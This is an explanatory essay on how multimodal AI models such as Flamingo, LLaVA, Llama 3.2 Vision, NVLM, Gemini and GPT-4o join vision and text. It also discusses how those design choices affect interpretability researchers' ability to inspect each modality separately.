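# How frontier AI labs built multimodal models from 2022 to 2026, and what their choices mean for inspecting text and vision separately

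## What it means to keep text and images separate inside a model

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images and sound. For example, a user might upload a bar chart and ask how much a company's revenue grew between two years, and the model has to read the chart and do the arithmetic correctly. Developers built Flamingo (2022) and LLaVA (2023) by adding vision to a language model that had already been trained. By 2026, several developers had instead trained one network on images and text together, in some cases without a separate vision module.

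The designs differ in how much of the network handles only one modality. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model computes internally. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a complicated compiled program back into readable source code. If pictures and words pass through different parts of a model, a researcher may be able to check a claim about one modality by examining or removing one part. A division that allows this is an interpretable separation. Many divisions between text and vision don't allow it, largely because "separate" has at least four meanings, and a model can be separate in one sense and thoroughly mixed in another.

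### How a transformer handles a picture and a question

Nearly all of these models are transformers. When the prompt is only text, the software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum for each token its residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

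Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a value vector for every token and the weights that set how much each token draws from the others, then computes a weighted sum of the value vectors for each token. The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector on its own.

A picture has to become a sequence of vectors too. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, uses training images of 224 by 224 pixels in its controlled experiments. Each image is cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 image tokens. Doubling the side length to 448 pixels quadruples the count to 1,024.

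There are two ways to get a patch into the backbone, the main transformer that processes the token sequence and produces the answer. One is to use a vision encoder, a separate network that first turns the image into vectors. Brown and colleagues use an encoder with 27 layers and 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, learned in training). The other is to skip the encoder and multiply each patch's pixel values by a single matrix, with some rescaling, to get a vector of the right length.

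An image token can contain information from more than one patch. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, runs them through an encoder and averages the results in groups of sixteen to produce 256 tokens. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Google model, built from an encoder and a small language model, that keeps all 4,096 tokens at the same resolution. Even without averaging, the encoder's attention layers pass information between patches, so the vector for the top-left patch can contain information about the bottom right.

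The image tokens then take their places in the sequence, usually ahead of the question, and the backbone processes everything together.

### A small example of mixing

Suppose that each vector is a single number. A text token has the value 1 and an image token has the value 5. In the first attention layer the text token gives a weight of 0.2 to the image token and 0.8 to itself:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

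The text token's new value is 1.8. (A real layer would also multiply by some matrices and add the result to the old value. Neither changes the point.)

Suppose the model has two sets of feed-forward weights, one for text tokens and one for image tokens. The text set receives 1.8, of which 0.8 came from the text and 1.0 from the picture. That split can't be recovered from the total, because a text value of 2 and an image value of 1 would also have given 1.8. From here on, the text weights are processing image information, and anyone who studied them assuming they handled only language would be wrong.

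Vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes it more plausible that text and image information could stay separate. Elhage and colleagues note that different heads can write to different subspaces of the stream without interfering, so a researcher might find image information in its own directions. But that finding would apply only to the trained model being studied, and separate feed-forward weights don't guarantee this separation. Elhage and colleagues also observe that information stays in the stream until a later layer actively deletes it, so a single early step that mixes text and image information can affect every later layer.

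### Four kinds of separation

The most visible kind of separation is a separate component, such as a vision encoder, a network with its own input and output that researchers can run without the language model. Brown and colleagues use the term "fusion boundary" for the first layer in which vision and text tokens can interact. Computation before the boundary involves only the image.

A model can have separate weights for images even where it processes text and images together. Brown and colleagues define dedicated vision capacity as parameters that only vision tokens use, whether or not they are in an encoder. They also build models with no encoder and insert vision-only modules into the early layers of the backbone, past the fusion boundary. Other designs, like the example above, give text and image tokens separate feed-forward weights but shared attention.

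Separate information concerns activations, the vectors that a model computes for one particular input. Image information is separate when the image activations don't depend on the text, and text information is separate when the text activations don't depend on the image. A model can have one kind of separation without the other. In the models of Brown and colleagues, image tokens attend to one another and text tokens attend only to what came earlier. With one picture at the front of the prompt, the image activations are therefore the same in every layer of the backbone whatever the user asks, while the text activations can include information from the picture from the first layer on. In PaliGemma, Beyer and colleagues let image tokens attend to the question as well, so that they can "lookahead" at the task and update accordingly. Changing the question therefore changes the activations at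 the image positions, even though the picture and the model's weights stay the same.

Finally, there is separate training, where developers finish a language model on text before they add vision. The division lasts if they then freeze the language model, or stop its weights from changing, because the original remains intact inside the multimodal model. PaliGemma began with two finished parts, but Beyer and colleagues then trained the whole system on a billion multimodal examples without freezing anything. Its vision encoder is still a separate component, but this training changed the language model's weights.

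These kinds of separation combine fairly freely, as four designs show:

| Design | Separate vision component | Vision-only weights | Language model finished before images arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, from Beyer and colleagues | Yes | In the encoder and its projection | Yes, then retrained with images |
| Encoder trained from scratch, from Brown and colleagues | Yes | In the encoder and its projection | No |
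| Vision modules inside the backbone, from Brown and colleagues | No | Mainly in early backbone layers | No |
| Encoder-free, from Brown and colleagues | No | Only in the patch projection | No |

In all four, text tokens can take in image information from the first layer of the backbone onwards. The four differ in how much they process the image before that layer. One passes it through 27 layers, while another does little more than a matrix multiplication.

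### What an inspector could do with each

If the model gives the wrong growth figure for the bar chart, an inspector could read the interface by recording the vectors that pass from the encoder to the backbone and testing what they contain, for example by training a small classifier to recover the height of each bar. PaliGemma makes the recording easy because its image tokens always sit at the front in a fixed number. If the bar heights are recoverable, the encoder passed them on, though the backbone may have ignored them. A failure is harder to interpret because the classifier may have been too weak. This kind of inspection needs a separate encoder. An encoder-free model also has an interface, but the data crossing it is close to raw pixels, so reading it reveals little beyond the picture itself.

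An image's measured contribution depends on how the inspector removes it. In the worked example, deleting the image from the prompt leaves the text token with only itself to attend to, so its weight on itself rises to 1 and its value falls from 1.8 to 1. By that measure, the image contributed 0.8. If the inspector instead keeps the attention weights as they were and sets the image's value to zero, the result is 0.8, which puts the image's contribution at 1.0. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure slightly different things. Neither reverses the changes that training on images made to the model's own weights. To exclude those changes as well, the inspector must be able to detach the vision parts and be left with the original language model. This requires that the vision parts have separate weights and that the language model stayed frozen while vision was added.

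A researcher who wants to know whether vision training changed how a model handles a written request needs a version without vision for comparison. That version already exists when the language model is trained before vision is added. PaliGemma, for example, was built from Gemma-2B, which is public. When images are present from the first step, someone has to train a separate text-only model. Brown and colleagues do this to compare benchmark scores, using the same total computing power for the text-only model. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, plot the loss (prediction error) of a text-only model as a control. A separately trained model works well for comparing scores and losses but much less well for comparing internals because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices to match and get identical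 behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same fact in the same direction, and an inspector cannot simply subtract one from the other.

The task with the most practical appeal is attributing an error to perception or to reasoning. A model that answers a question about a chart incorrectly may have misread a bar, or it may have read the chart correctly and miscalculated the percentage. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey of designs from Tencent and several universities. They argue that it becomes essential in models where all modalities share one network, because both kinds of error then involve the same parameters. As a remedy, they cite scoring each written step of the model's reasoning. This requires no architectural separation, but it does depend on the written steps reflecting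 what the model computed.

An encoder would only partly help the inspector attribute an error to perception or reasoning. If she could show that the bar heights never reached the interface, the fault would lie in perception. If they did reach it and the answer is still wrong, she cannot conclude that the reasoning failed, because perception continues past the fusion boundary, in the backbone, which still has to find the two relevant bars among all the others. In PaliGemma, the image activations depend on the question from the first backbone layer onward.

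### Late, mid and early fusion

Engineers usually classify these designs by when or where the modalities are combined, which they call fusion. The May 2026 survey by An and colleagues formally defines three types. Here, E is an encoder, P is a projection that converts the encoder's output to the language model's format, and m is the input in one modality.

- Late fusion is G(LLM(P(E(m)))), with an encoder and projection for each modality, a language model behind them and an output stage G attached at the end. LLaVA is their standard case.
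- Mid fusion is Backbone(C(E(m))), where C is some mechanism, such as cross-attention or a deep stack of adapters, that feeds encoder features into the intermediate layers of a backbone shared by all modalities. They put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL here.
- Early fusion is Transformer(T(m)), where one operator T maps every modality into a shared space and a single transformer does the rest, with no independent encoder. Meta's Chameleon is an example.

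Mid and early fusion count as "native" on this scheme, and late fusion does not.

Some models don't fit neatly into one category. When discussing training, An and colleagues describe mid fusion as the regime in which training first changes the encoder's weights, which is a different test from where the features enter. PaliGemma is late fusion by its wiring, because a single linear layer connects the encoder to the start of the language model, but mid fusion by its training, because no part of it stayed frozen. Llama 4 is also hard to classify, because An and colleagues list it among models with a vision encoder but later discuss its training method under early fusion.

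Other papers use the same terms differently. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), a study from Apple and Sorbonne University, Shukor, Fini and colleagues use "early fusion" for models with almost no parameters specific to one modality, and "late fusion" for models that typically connect a vision encoder to a language model. They call a model "native" if it is trained from scratch on all modalities at once, so a late-fusion model can be native, which An and colleagues rule out by definition. Liew and colleagues use "early" and "late" for when images enter training, and every model in their experiments has a pretrained vision encoder, including the early-fusion ones. *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures* (Wadekar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2024) calls any design early fusion if the modalities join at the model's input, with or without encoders. By this definition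 PaliGemma is an early-fusion model. The paper classifies Flamingo as "deep fusion".

Developers' terminology adds to the confusion. Meta calls Llama 4 natively multimodal with early fusion, but the same passage describes a vision encoder that Meta trained separately alongside a frozen Llama model. "Natively multimodal" is best read as a developer's claim that training combined the modalities from an early stage, whether or not the model has an encoder.

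The term "late fusion" has an older meaning, from systems that classify rather than converse, that could mislead readers interested in inspection. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2026), it means training one classifier on images and another on text, then combining their output probabilities. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) lists interpretability among the advantages of this arrangement, because a researcher can examine each modality's prediction separately. This is possible because the image classifier never has access to the text. Many papers also use the term for a language model with a vision encoder, but that design doesn't have the same advantage. It produces no separate prediction from the image, only vectors that the backbone then mixes with the words.

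## 2022 to 2024: attaching vision to a finished language model

By 2022 several labs had language models that had taken a great deal of computing power to train. The way to add image input that took the least computing power was to keep one of these models, add a pretrained vision encoder, and train a smaller component to connect the two. Developers connected them in two ways. In a cross-attention design, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, the image vectors stay outside the text sequence, and added layers let the text positions attend to them. In an adapter design, such as LLaVA, a small projection turns the image vectors into extra tokens in the same sequence as the words.

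An inspector can switch off vision in Flamingo and get the original language model back exactly. She can't do this with LLaVA, even though it also has a separate vision encoder and looks about as easy to take apart on a diagram.

### Flamingo

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) describes three models, the largest with 80 billion parameters. About 70 billion of those parameters belong to Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had already trained on text. The team froze Chinchilla and trained new parts around it.

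A picture first goes through the vision encoder, a convolutional network that the team trained beforehand on pictures and their captions. This training was contrastive: it moved each picture's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The team then froze the encoder as well. Its output is a grid of vectors covering the picture. For video, it processes one frame per second, so a long clip can produce many vectors.

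The Perceiver Resampler then reduces any number of encoder vectors to 64, whether they come from a single picture or a long video. It has 64 learned query vectors, and each one produces its own weighted mixture of all the encoder vectors.

These vectors never enter the text sequence. Instead, the team inserted new layers between Chinchilla's own. In any attention layer, the weights come from comparing a query, computed from the token that receives information, with a key, computed from each token that could supply it. In the new cross-attention layers the queries come from the text, while the keys and values come from the 64 image vectors. The result at each text position is therefore a weighted sum of image values. The layer scales this result with a gate and adds it to the text:

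output = x + tanh(a) × cross-attention(x, image)

Here x is the vector at one text position and a is a single number that the layer learns. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) is 0. The team set a to 0 in every layer before training started, so at that point the output is simply x. Whatever picture goes in, the untrained Flamingo computes exactly what Chinchilla would have computed from the text. Training then moves a away from 0. At a = 0.5, tanh(a) is about 0.46, so the layer lets through 46% of the added signal. If x is 2 and the cross-attention result is 3, the output is

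2 + 0.46 × 3 = 3.38

A feed-forward layer with its own gate follows each cross-attention layer. Removing the gates from the 3-billion-parameter model lowered its overall score on five benchmarks from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable.

Inserting a cross-attention layer at every fourth Chinchilla layer, rather than at every layer, sped up training by 66% and lowered the overall score by only 1.9 points. The 9-billion-parameter model uses this spacing, and the 80-billion-parameter model has a cross-attention layer at every seventh layer.

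Flamingo's results were very strong for 2022. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, the largest Flamingo model scored 67.6 on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The best specialised system at the time scored 80.2, but only after training on 444,000 examples of the task. Flamingo beat the specialised systems on six of the 16 benchmarks without training on those tasks.

### Switching Flamingo's vision off

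Training Flamingo left Chinchilla's weights unchanged, so setting every gate to 0 afterward restores Chinchilla. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *NVLM*, NVIDIA's comparison of designs, that a user can turn the gates on for multimodal tasks and off for text, which guarantees that text performance doesn't degrade. With the gates off, every activation is also the same as in Chinchilla, so anything researchers have established about Chinchilla holds for Flamingo on text.

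This stops being true once the prompt contains a picture. After the first gated layer, the text vectors contain image information, and Chinchilla's frozen layers process it along with the words. These layers also carry it between parts of the prompt. When there are several pictures, each text position attends directly only to the picture just before it, so information about earlier pictures has to arrive through Chinchilla's own attention layers.

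The gated layers do make an image's contribution easier to measure. In the worked example of the previous section, deleting the image and setting its value to zero gave different answers, because the words and the picture competed for the same attention weights. A gated layer has no such competition. Both methods take the output from 3.38 back to 2, so within that layer the contribution is 1.38. (The ambiguity returns if the inspector removes only part of the picture, since the 64 image vectors do compete with one another.)

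She can also record what each gated layer adds at each text position. Image information enters the text only through these layers, so this gives her a complete account of where it enters. The gate values alone are a poor substitute, because each gate is multiplied by its layer's result. A gate of 0.2 on a result of 10 adds as much as a gate of 0.8 on a result of 2.5. Alayrac and colleagues plotted the gate values for the 3-billion-parameter model and found that the values grew quickly from 0 at every depth and seemed larger in deeper layers. The paper warned against drawing strong conclusions from this.

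Reading the interface is harder because each of the resampler's 64 outputs can mix information from across the image. Dai and colleagues found that a resampler made models worse at transcribing scanned documents, and they suspect that this mixing disrupts the spatial relationships between patches. An inspector looking for the height of one bar in a chart would do better to read the encoder's grid, but that would show only what the encoder extracted, not what the resampler passed on.

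Flamingo has all four kinds of separation in some form. The encoder and resampler are separate components with vision-only weights. The gated layers are a borderline case of vision-only weights, because they run at text positions but do nothing without an image. Information is only partly separate, because the text vectors depend on the image from the first gated layer onwards, although the image vectors never depend on the text. Chinchilla's training was separate, since DeepMind finished training it on text and did not change its weights afterwards. The encoder's training was less separate, because it used captions from the start.

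DeepMind kept Flamingo's code and data proprietary. Researchers outside the company had to work with open reproductions such as OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS.

### LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5

A year later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, which has no resampler, no gates and no added layers in the language model. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that OpenAI had trained contrastively on pictures and captions. Its language model is Vicuna, an open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. A single matrix connects them:

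H = W × Z

Z holds the encoder's vectors, and W converts each of them to the length of a word vector. The resulting vectors, H, go into the sequence as if they were word vectors. In the later LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projection converts 576 image vectors from 1,024 numbers each to 5,120. A single matrix of that shape has about 5.2 million entries, a tiny number compared with the 13 billion parameters of the language model.

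Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages:

| Stage | Training data | Vision encoder | Projection | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 595,000 pictures with captions | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| Instruction tuning | 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning problems about pictures | Frozen | Trained | Trained |

"Visual Instruction Tuning" likens the alignment stage to training "a compatible visual tokenizer" for the frozen language model. For the instruction stage, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

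Within months, the same group improved the model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). They replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, moved to a version of CLIP that takes 336-pixel images, and added several question-answering datasets. The two-layer network accounted for little of the improvement. It raised the score on MME, a test of perception with yes/no questions, from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2, while adding VQAv2 to the training data had already raised it from 809.6 to 1,197.0.

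LLaVA-1.5 took about a day to train on one machine with eight GPUs, while DeepMind had trained the largest Flamingo for 15 days on 1,536 of Google's TPU chips. A university group could afford the adapter design, which must have contributed a lot to its spread.

### Where the picture and the words meet in LLaVA

CLIP processes the picture without access to the question, so the image information stays separate from the text through the projection. The two first mix in Vicuna's first attention layer, where the image tokens and the words are in one sequence and each word can draw on any token before it. If 576 image tokens came before a 20-token question and an attention head spread its weight evenly, the question's last token would put 576/596, or 97%, of its attention on the picture. Trained heads don't spread their weight evenly, and researchers have since studied what they do in models like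 this one. But nothing in the design keeps image information out of the text tokens at any layer of Vicuna.

Text can also affect the image tokens, but only if it comes before the image in the prompt, because tokens in Vicuna attend only to earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question during training. An inspector can keep the text from affecting the image activations by putting the image first.

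Another difficulty is that the instruction stage changes Vicuna. *Vision-Flan* (2024) tested how much each part of a LLaVA-style model learns in this stage. Training the language model alone worked about as well as training it together with the projection, while training the projection alone worked much worse. When the trained projection was replaced with the one from before the instruction stage, the model kept more than 90% of its performance on most tasks. Most of what the model learned about using images in this stage was therefore in the language model's weights.

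The language model can stay frozen throughout. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of notes from a conference tutorial, reports that training only the projection was enough for a chat demonstration, though it took longer. This doesn't really conflict with the Vision-Flan result, because a demonstration is less demanding than a set of benchmarks. Dai and colleagues say that freezing the language model in an adapter design leads to poor results on vision tasks, which they attribute to the projection's very limited capacity. If they are right, the small projection that reduces LLaVA's compute needs is also the reason its developers retrain the language model.

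LLaVA therefore has a separate vision encoder and a few more vision-only weights in the projection. Its image and text information are separate only up to the backbone, and its training is separate only until the instruction stage. The interface is its best feature for inspection. It has one vector per patch rather than 64 mixtures, and because the encoder stayed frozen, findings about the public CLIP model apply directly to LLaVA's encoder. An inspector could test whether information about the bars' heights reached Vicuna, though, as with PaliGemma, finding it there would not prove that a wrong answer came from faulty reasoning.

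She can't detach vision from LLaVA, because the instruction stage altered the language model and removing the picture doesn't undo that. She can still compare the altered model with the public Vicuna. It began as a copy of Vicuna, so the internals of the two should be much easier to line up than those of two models trained from scratch.

### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta went back to cross-attention in 2024, on a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments in which Meta added vision to its finished text models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. These versions, which other papers call Llama 3-V, were not yet ready for release. Meta later released Llama 3.2 Vision, which has the same structure. *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) describes it as a ViT-H/14 encoder joined to the Llama 3.1 text models by cross-attention layers.

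Meta built the encoder from a contrastively trained network of 630 million parameters, adding eight layers to bring it to 850 million. Meta had observed that encoders trained this way lose fine detail about where things are, so it passed on features from five intermediate layers along with the final features, for a total of 7,680 numbers per patch. Still images don't go through a resampler, so their vectors keep their places in the patch grid.

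A cross-attention layer comes after every fourth layer of the language model. In the largest model these layers have about 100 billion parameters, so roughly a fifth of the finished network is used to feed image information into the language model. Meta trained these layers on about six billion image-text pairs with the text weights frozen. Unlike DeepMind, it kept training the image encoder, because this improved results, especially on reading text in images. Before fine-tuning the model for conversation, Meta replaced the base language model with its instruction-tuned version, keeping the same cross-attention layers, and froze the new text weights too.

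Meta gave four reasons for building the model this way:

- The vision and language work could go on in parallel.
- It avoided the complications of pretraining on text and images together. Meta names the conversion of images into tokens, the different levels of prediction error that are normal for each modality, and competition between modalities.
- It guaranteed that adding vision would not affect performance on text-only tasks.
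- It saved computation when the model is in use, because full-resolution images don't pass through the feed-forward layers of the language model.

Meta wanted the guarantee about text for performance, and does not list inspection among its reasons. Because the guarantee rests on frozen weights, it also gives an inspector what she needs to detach vision.

Keeping image tokens out of the language model's sequence saved a lot of computation. In Meta's training data, an image had 2,308 tokens on average and the accompanying text had 192. If the image tokens had gone into the sequence, the language model would have processed 2,500 tokens instead of 192, about thirteen times as many. But Meta had to rebalance the work between its chips, and it ran into numerical errors during training. Meta thought the most likely cause was that image tokens enter the language model through every cross-attention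 layer, so small errors compound. Because the image enters through all these layers, an inspector who wants to stop a detail of the picture from reaching the text would have to block every one of them or change the encoder's output before it reaches any of them.

Meta's design varied by modality. For speech, it used an adapter design, which puts the converted sound into the sequence as tokens, and still kept the language model frozen. This combination may have worked because Meta trained the speech encoder along with the adapter, so the learning was not confined to a small projection.

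In July 2024 the largest of these models scored close to the best commercial ones, even though Meta had kept its text model frozen. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it scored 64.5, compared with 56.4 for GPT-4V, 68.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69.1 for GPT-4o. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, it scored 92.6 and GPT-4o scored 92.8. All of these scores are now far out of date.

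Text and vision are separated in much the same ways as in Flamingo, which permits much the same tests. An inspector can recover the text model by leaving out the cross-attention layers, and can record what each of these layers adds. The interface is easier to interpret than Flamingo's because its vectors correspond to patches. Meta's description of the training concerns the experimental models of July 2024, so the text weights in the released version may differ. An inspector can check this by comparing them with the public weights of Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning the whole model would also change the text weights.

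The release gave researchers an open model of each design. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of how models read charts, includes both the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, a later member of the LLaVA family. But the two models also differ in their encoders and language models, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence about which connection works better.

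### NVLM: the designs side by side

None of the early comparisons isolated the effect of how vision was attached to the language model. In results published by Liu and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 80.0 on VQAv2, while IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter reproduction of Flamingo, scored 60.0. The gap can't be attributed to LLaVA-1.5's adapter alone, because the two systems also used different language models and training data, and LLaVA-1.5 had trained on questions from VQAv2 itself.

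To compare the designs on equal terms, Dai and colleagues built three versions of NVLM with the same training data, frozen vision encoder (InternViT-6B) and language model (Qwen2-72B-Instruct). NVLM-D is an adapter design with a two-layer projection. NVLM-X has ten gated cross-attention layers, one for every eight layers of the language model, and no resampler. NVLM-H is a hybrid of the two.

All three NVLM models cut a large picture into up to six tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole picture. Each tile or thumbnail becomes 256 tokens, so a picture can produce up to 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. NVLM-D puts all of these image tokens in the text sequence, NVLM-X puts none there, and NVLM-H includes only those from the thumbnail. In NVLM-H, the text tokens attend to the tiles through cross-attention.

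Training began with both the encoder and the language model frozen. In the fine-tuning stage, Dai and colleagues also trained the language model, mixing in carefully chosen text-only data to protect its abilities. They also trained a version of NVLM-X with the language model frozen throughout, as in Flamingo and Llama 3-V.

| | NVLM-D (adapter) | NVLM-X (cross-attention) | NVLM-X, language model frozen | NVLM-H (hybrid) |
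|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set (college-level questions) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 60.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 65.2 | 64.6 | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.0 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 83.3 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 92.6 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 853 | 828 | 722 | 831 |
| Change in text-only average | +4.3 | +2.5 | 0 by design | +2.7 |
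| Training speed at 34 billion parameters, samples per second | 28.8 | 50.6 | not reported | 36.2 |

The design made no difference on everyday photographs. The adapter version was best at reading charts and documents, by almost ten points on DocVQA, and the cross-attention version trained 1.76 times as fast. The hybrid did slightly better than both on the two reasoning benchmarks, MMMU and MathVista, and trained at a speed between theirs.

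For inspection, the column with the frozen language model matters most, because it shows how much performance is lost by keeping the original model recoverable. Freezing did not lower scores on photographs, but it lowered them by three points on MMMU and by between six and seven points on charts and documents. This seems to contradict the Flamingo paper, in which Alayrac and colleagues found that training the language model lowered the overall score on vision tasks from 70.7 to 62.7. They attributed the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on something new.

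The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contradiction. DeepMind trained the language model throughout multimodal training, then tested it with a few examples in the prompt. NVIDIA trained it only in the last stage, with good text data in the mixture. NVIDIA's fine-tuning data also included the training sets of several benchmarks, including ChartQA and DocVQA, and a model with more trainable weights can probably make better use of that data.

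How much freezing the language model hurts performance also depends on how a developer builds the rest of the system. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3-V, which also had a frozen language model, scored 92.2 on DocVQA, 16 points above the frozen NVLM-X and nine above the unfrozen one. Meta placed cross-attention layers twice as densely as NVLM-X did, kept training the vision encoder and used far more image-text pairs, any of which might account for the gap. Without an unfrozen Llama 3-V for comparison, we can't tell whether freezing lowered Meta's score, but the result shows that this design doesn't always produce document scores as low as the frozen NVLM-X's.

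Removing vision from any of the three main versions of NVLM doesn't recover the original Qwen2, because fine-tuning changed the language model in all of them. Setting the gates to 0 removes the image completely in NVLM-X, but in NVLM-H it removes only the tiles and leaves the thumbnail. In NVLM-H, this could be a rough test of whether a wrong answer came from the fine detail of a picture, provided that the model still works properly without its tiles. An inspector can run the same checks on NVLM-D as on LLaVA. All three versions have a public encoder with unchanged weights and a public language model for comparison.

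The text-only scores are a reason for caution about such comparisons. Three adapter models from other groups had lost between 6.3 and 6.9 points on text benchmarks relative to the language models they started from. NVLM-D gained 4.3 points, mostly in mathematics and coding, which Dai and colleagues credit to their text data and to the many mathematics problems with images in the training mixture. A gain is as much a sign of change as a loss, so an inspector needs to recheck findings about Qwen2 before applying them to NVLM-D.

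By September 2024, developers who wanted the best scores had a reason to retrain the language model, and good text data removed the main argument against it. Some labs had already gone further and trained on several modalities from the start. Dai and colleagues found that idea conceptually compelling but saw no clear evidence that it gave better results on vision-language tasks than starting from a text model.

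## December 2023 to April 2025: training on text, images and sound from the start

In December 2023, nine months before NVIDIA published NVLM, Google announced a model trained on several modalities together from the start. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Chameleon followed in May 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. Because all of these models were trained this way, an inspector can't expect to recover a finished text model by switching vision off.

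People often assume that the separate vision and speech components disappeared as well. Where the developers published enough to check, they mostly hadn't.

### Gemini: what Google disclosed

Google's report on the first version, *Gemini* (2023), covers three sizes of model, called Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google trained the models on text, images, audio and video together, which is what it means by "natively multimodal". Their input can mix text, images and audio in any order, with video entered as a series of frames.

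Google writes that Gemini's visual encoding was inspired by three of its own models, Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI, but that Gemini differs in being multimodal from the beginning and able to output images as discrete tokens. Google doesn't give the structure or size of a vision encoder or explain how image vectors reach the backbone. A diagram shows image and text tokens interleaved in one input sequence, which suggests an arrangement closer to LLaVA's than to Flamingo's cross-attention, but the diagram is only a sketch. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) lists Gemini among the models that fuse modality-specific encoders or decoders, but the paper came from Meta, so this is an outside interpretation.

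Gemini 1.0 takes in sound as features from the Universal Speech Model, a speech network Google had already developed, because converting speech to text would lose nuances. So a model that is natively multimodal by Google's own definition still has a component that processes sound before the backbone does. Google doesn't say whether it kept training the speech network along with the rest of the model, and it gives parameter counts only for the two Nano models (1.8 and 3.25 billion).

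Google asked whether a jointly trained model could match models built for a single domain. It concluded that one could, because Gemini Ultra set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including all nine for images and all five for speech. These results show that joint training is compatible with strong performance, but not that joint training caused it, since Google compared Ultra with other models and not with a Gemini that had vision added afterwards.

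Google disclosed even less about vision in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), crediting the improvement in image and video understanding to "architectural changes" without saying what they were. The only measurement it gave is that a video frame can now take up 66 tokens instead of 258, which lets a million-token context hold about three hours of video instead of one. For sound, Google adopted causal representations, in which the representation of each moment depends only on the audio up to that point, so the model can process speech as it arrives.

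Google also states that Gemini 2.5 is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model in which some layers have many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a learned router activates a few of them for each token. Google's description of the architecture leaves out the number of experts and whether image tokens go to different experts from text tokens. An inspector couldn't tell from it whether the model still used the speech features of 2023, or what kind of vision encoder it had, if any. She also couldn't examine the weights, because Google keeps them private.

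### GPT-4o's voice mode and the transcript it replaced

OpenAI disclosed just as little about GPT-4o's structure, but it did describe the system GPT-4o replaced. According to *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), ChatGPT's earlier Voice Mode chained three models. A simple model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated a written reply from the transcript, and another simple model turned the reply into speech.

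The chain took 2.8 seconds to respond on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o takes 0.32 seconds on average and 0.232 at best, making it about 17 times as fast as the GPT-4 chain on average. Merging the models probably doesn't explain the whole speedup, since OpenAI says GPT-4o runs twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo for developers. GPT-4o can also process tone of voice, background noise and the presence of a second speaker, and it can produce laughter and singing. GPT-4 could do none of this in the chain.

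Everything that passed from one model to the next in the chain was readable text, which is not true of images in Flamingo or LLaVA. Suppose a user asks aloud for 15% of 80 and hears the answer "40". If the transcript reads "50% of 80", the first model transcribed the question wrongly. If the transcript is right and the written reply is "40", GPT-4 got the arithmetic wrong. If the written reply is "12", the speech model made the error. An inspector can work this out from the transcript and the written reply, without access to any weights or activations. GPT-4 received only words, whereas PaliGemma's backbone still has to interpret the picture.

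The first model discarded everything in the user's speech except the words, including tone. Because of this, the transcript was a complete record of what GPT-4 received from that speech, which made the input easy to inspect.

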